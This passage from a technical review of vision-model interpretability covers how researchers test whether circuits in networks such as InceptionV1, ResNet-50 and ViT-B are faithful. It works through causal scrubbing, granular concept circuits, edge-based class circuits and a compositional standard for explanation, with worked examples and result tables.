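Here $p(x)$ is how common image $x$ is among natural images, $s(x)$ is the feature's activation and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour images that activate the feature. In the example, if the weight grows by half with each unit of activation, only a quarter of the weighted total above the cutoff is within one unit of the cutoff.

They show that, for the same average activation, this choice stays as close as possible to the natural distribution. In a two-dimensional simulation with an average score of 7, its distance from the original distribution was 0.51, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. This is a clear but modest improvement over a cutoff, which had a distance of 0.62. To apply the idea to real features, they steer an image-generating diffusion model towards images that activate a feature of the vision transformer DINOv3. The resulting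 images therefore also depend on what the diffusion model learned from its training data.

These biases matter less for the best-studied units in InceptionV1, because the evidence for the curve and high-low frequency detectors includes artificial images whose angle, size or frequency the researchers controlled. They are a more serious problem for the many units that researchers inspected for only a few minutes before naming.

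How much the pictures help people is also uncertain. The experiments by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel described earlier suggest that people can often recognise a unit's strongest responses but cannot predict the more moderate ones, which a layer-by-layer explanation also needs.

### Faithfulness

Because of these problems with labels, many researchers now test circuits by what they do. A circuit is faithful if it can reproduce the full network's behaviour when everything outside it is switched off or replaced. One way to express this, used in *Causal scrubbing*, is the share of the loss recovered:

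$$\frac{\ell_{\text{random}}-\ell_{\text{circuit}}}{\ell_{\text{random}}-\ell_{\text{full}}}$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the answers are, and $\ell_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the network's answers among the inputs. With losses of 7 for shuffled answers, 1 for the full network and 2 for the circuit, the circuit recovers 83%. This percentage is useful for comparing explanations, but it can be negative or above 100%, so it isn't literally the fraction of the network that someone has understood.

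The score also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the network. They can set its activations to zero, to their averages, or to their values on another randomly chosen input. The first two methods can put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a network that normally uses modules 1 and 2, but switches to module 3 if module 2 outputs zero. Setting module 2 to zero therefore makes it look unimportant, while giving it an activation from another input shows that the network depends on it.

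This problem also arises in practice. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which such experiments vary and tests three published language-model circuits. Two were much less faithful than reported when tested more precisely. Any report of a vision circuit's faithfulness should therefore describe what replaced the missing parts.

### Granular concept circuits

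The Circuits group traced connections by hand, which is too slow for large networks. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, automate this tracing for a given image. Their method starts from neurons that respond more strongly to the image than to 99% of other images, and follows their connections forward one layer at a time. A neuron here means a channel in a convolutional network or one dimension of a hidden layer in a transformer.

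The method keeps a connection only if it passes two tests. One uses the neuron sensitivity score, which measures how much a later neuron's activation falls when an earlier neuron is set to zero. The method counts any rise as zero and divides each fall by the total fall across the later neurons. If setting a neuron to zero lowers the activations of two later neurons by 2 and 0.5 and raises a third by 1, the scores are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. A connection passes this test if its score is unusually high.

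The semantic flow score measures how similar the images are that the two neurons respond to. It is the fraction of the earlier neuron's top images, the ones that activate it most, that are also among the later neuron's top images. If the two neurons share 30 of their top 100 images, the score is 0.3. The connection stays if the score is above the average for the layer.

Each starting neuron gives one circuit, and an image usually has several. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. For a peacock, one circuit went from broad blue tones to blue scales, then to blue patterns on decorative objects.

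Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by removing all the neurons in them and measuring the network's score for each image's class, averaged over 100 ImageNet images. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons at random or from outside the circuits.

| Neurons removed | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Those in the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
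| Random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

The circuits contain neurons that the network needs for these images. But the comparison with randomly chosen neurons somewhat favours the circuits, because they start from the most active neurons, while most random neurons do little for a given image. Removing equally active neurons that the method had rejected would be a fairer test of the connections. The experiment also doesn't run the circuits alone, so it shows that they are necessary but not that they are sufficient.

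The two scores would miss some of the InceptionV1 circuits described earlier. Almost all the large weights into a black-and-white detector come from colour units that inhibit it, and the sensitivity score counts inhibition as zero. The semantic score could reject the inputs of a high-low frequency detector, because a fine-texture unit responds most to images filled with fine texture, and the high-low detector should not respond to those. Requiring both neurons to respond strongly to the same images favours features that become gradually more specific, such as the peacock's blues, over features that combine dissimilar parts.

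In a study with 33 participants, more than 90% found the connections appropriate. That is useful for helping people inspect a model, but a connection can seem appropriate to people without being the one that matters most to the network.

### Circuits made of edges

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits that can perform a task without the rest of the network. Its method, Vi-CD, works on vision transformers and selects connections between components, called edges, instead of neurons. The components are attention heads, which move information between image patches, and MLP blocks, small networks that process each patch separately. An edge is one component's contribution to a later one through the residual stream.

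If $E$ is the set of all edges and $E_C$ the edges in a circuit, the circuit is faithful for a task when

$$M(E)-M(E_C)\le\epsilon$$

where $M$ measures performance and $\epsilon$ is the loss that researchers are willing to accept. A class circuit is a faithful circuit for one category, together with the images and the performance measure used to test it.

Vi-CD needs something to put on the edges outside the circuit. For each photograph $x$, it uses an altered version $\tilde x$, in which an image-editing model has removed the object and filled in the background. Component $v$ then receives

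$$\text{in}_v=\sum_u\big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $r_u$ is the output of component $u$, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. In a picture of a zebra, edges in the circuit carry information from the picture with the zebra, and all the others carry information from the empty savannah. The method goes through the edges in turn and drops each one whose removal barely changes the score for the class.

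Żukowska and colleagues used 128 correctly classified photographs per class. On ViT-B, a standard transformer trained on ImageNet, the circuits reached almost perfect accuracy for their class with fewer than 10% of the edges. The best competing method, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. Circuits for OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions, were also accurate with few edges.

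Related classes had similar circuits, as measured by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more edges with each other than with the circuit for a revolver. The revolver circuit was most similar to those for rifles. When the team searched for the same class again with different images, the two circuits had a similarity of only 0.6 to 0.8, which for circuits of 100 edges each means sharing between 75 and 89. The team suggests that the network contains several partly overlapping ways to recognise each class, and that each search samples from a range of possible circuits. If so, it is misleading to call any one of them "the circuit for a zebra", even if it is faithful.

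All the test images for a class circuit contain that class, so a zebra circuit that labelled every image "zebra" would also score 100%. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because combined circuits could tell two classes apart without more training. The edges outside the circuit also still carry information about the background, so the result concerns how the network recognises the object given everything else in the scene.

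In similar work on convolutional networks, the share of connections a circuit needs varies widely. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that category circuits need a median of 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score. The circuits found by Andrade (2025) reached 90.9% with an average sparsity of 45.3%, which leaves about half the connections whether sparsity counts those kept or those removed. These figures depend on the target the researchers set, so they don't measure a fixed property of the networks.

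In the first of these studies, removing connections often raised the score above that of the full network, to a median peak of 188% with 13.3% of the connections left. The suggested reason is that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between categories, and a circuit for one category has no competitors. A circuit that scores higher than the full network would pass the test $M(E)-M(E_C)\le\epsilon$ because the difference is negative, even though it doesn't behave like the network. A stricter definition would limit the difference in both directions.

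### Faithful circuits with unexplained parts

A class circuit can be faithful even if nobody understands anything in it. ViT-B has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Żukowska and colleagues simplify by treating all the heads in a layer as sharing one input, which gives roughly 2,000 possible edges. A circuit with 10% of them has about 200, but each edge carries hundreds of numbers for every patch of the image and can lead to an MLP block with millions of weights. The circuit shows which components need to pass information to each other, but not what that information is or how they use it.

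*Causal scrubbing* makes the same point with the extreme example of a table that lists the network's output for every input. The table reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly but explains nothing. Researchers can therefore use faithfulness to rule out a wrong explanation, but not to confirm that they have explained the network.

In InceptionV1's early circuits, people understand what the high-low frequency detectors and their inputs respond to, and how the weights combine them, but nobody has measured how much of the network's behaviour this account reproduces. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining this kind of understanding with class circuits that are known to be faithful to the network's behaviour, by finding which neurons along a circuit's edges carry interpretable information. For now, the faithful circuits and the understood features mostly come from different networks, so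 findings about one can't fill gaps in the other.

### A formal standard

In a 2020 talk, Olah proposed fully understanding a single network as a challenge and asked how to formalise that goal. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) offer an answer based on category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together.

One approach separates a model's syntax (its parts and how they connect) from its semantics (what each part computes). An interpretation describes every part, and the description must be the same whether it is based on the part's place in the structure or on what the part computes. A label such as "cat detector" fails this test if the unit actually detects whiskers.

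Their condition for faithfulness applies to each part separately. Someone who has only the description of a part $f$ must be able to rebuild it closely enough:

$$d\big(f,\ \text{rebuild}(\text{describe}(f))\big)\le\epsilon$$

$d$ measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt version over the images that matter for the purpose. This test is stricter than the one for a class circuit, which compares only final answers. "Curve Circuits" informally did something close to this when it turned a description of curve detectors back into weights.

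Many explanations could satisfy this condition, including useless ones that copy out every weight. Gauderis and colleagues therefore prefer the shortest. They split the length of a full description of the model into two parts:

$$L(\text{model})=L(\text{explanation})+L(\text{model}\mid\text{explanation})$$

The last term is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the model. The factorisation of the high-low frequency detectors fits this scheme well. It replaced 10,368 weights with 492 numbers, making the explanation about 21 times shorter, but the size of the correction has not been measured.

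The framework lets researchers rearrange a model into simpler parts, which need not be neurons or layers, as long as the model still computes the same function. Gauderis and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies an animal and its colour through tangled mechanisms, which an equivalent model keeps separate. They also point out that a computation can often be spread over several layers or squeezed into fewer, so layers may not be the natural steps of an explanation. The layer-by-layer argument assumes that they are. The rearranged model could also be very large. *Causal scrubbing* notes that an explanation of a polysemantic network generally has to be as big as the network would be if every feature had its own unit.

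If every part is rebuilt exactly, the whole is too. With a tolerance, this no longer follows automatically. Suppose that each layer adds an error of up to $\epsilon$ and multiplies the error it receives by up to $K$. After $L$ layers, the total error is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{L-1})$$

| Growth per layer ($K$) | After 5 layers | After 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9ε | 2ε |
| 1 | 5ε | 20ε |
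| 1.5 | 13ε | about 6,600ε |

If the layers shrink errors, 20 approximate descriptions are hardly worse than two. If each layer enlarges errors by half, the upper limit on the total error becomes too large to be useful, although the real error could still be much smaller. This is more useful than the earlier arithmetic because researchers can estimate $K$ by making small changes to a layer's activations and measuring how much those changes grow. The first five layers of InceptionV1 would be a sensible place to test this, since most of their units already have descriptions that researchers could try to turn back into weights.
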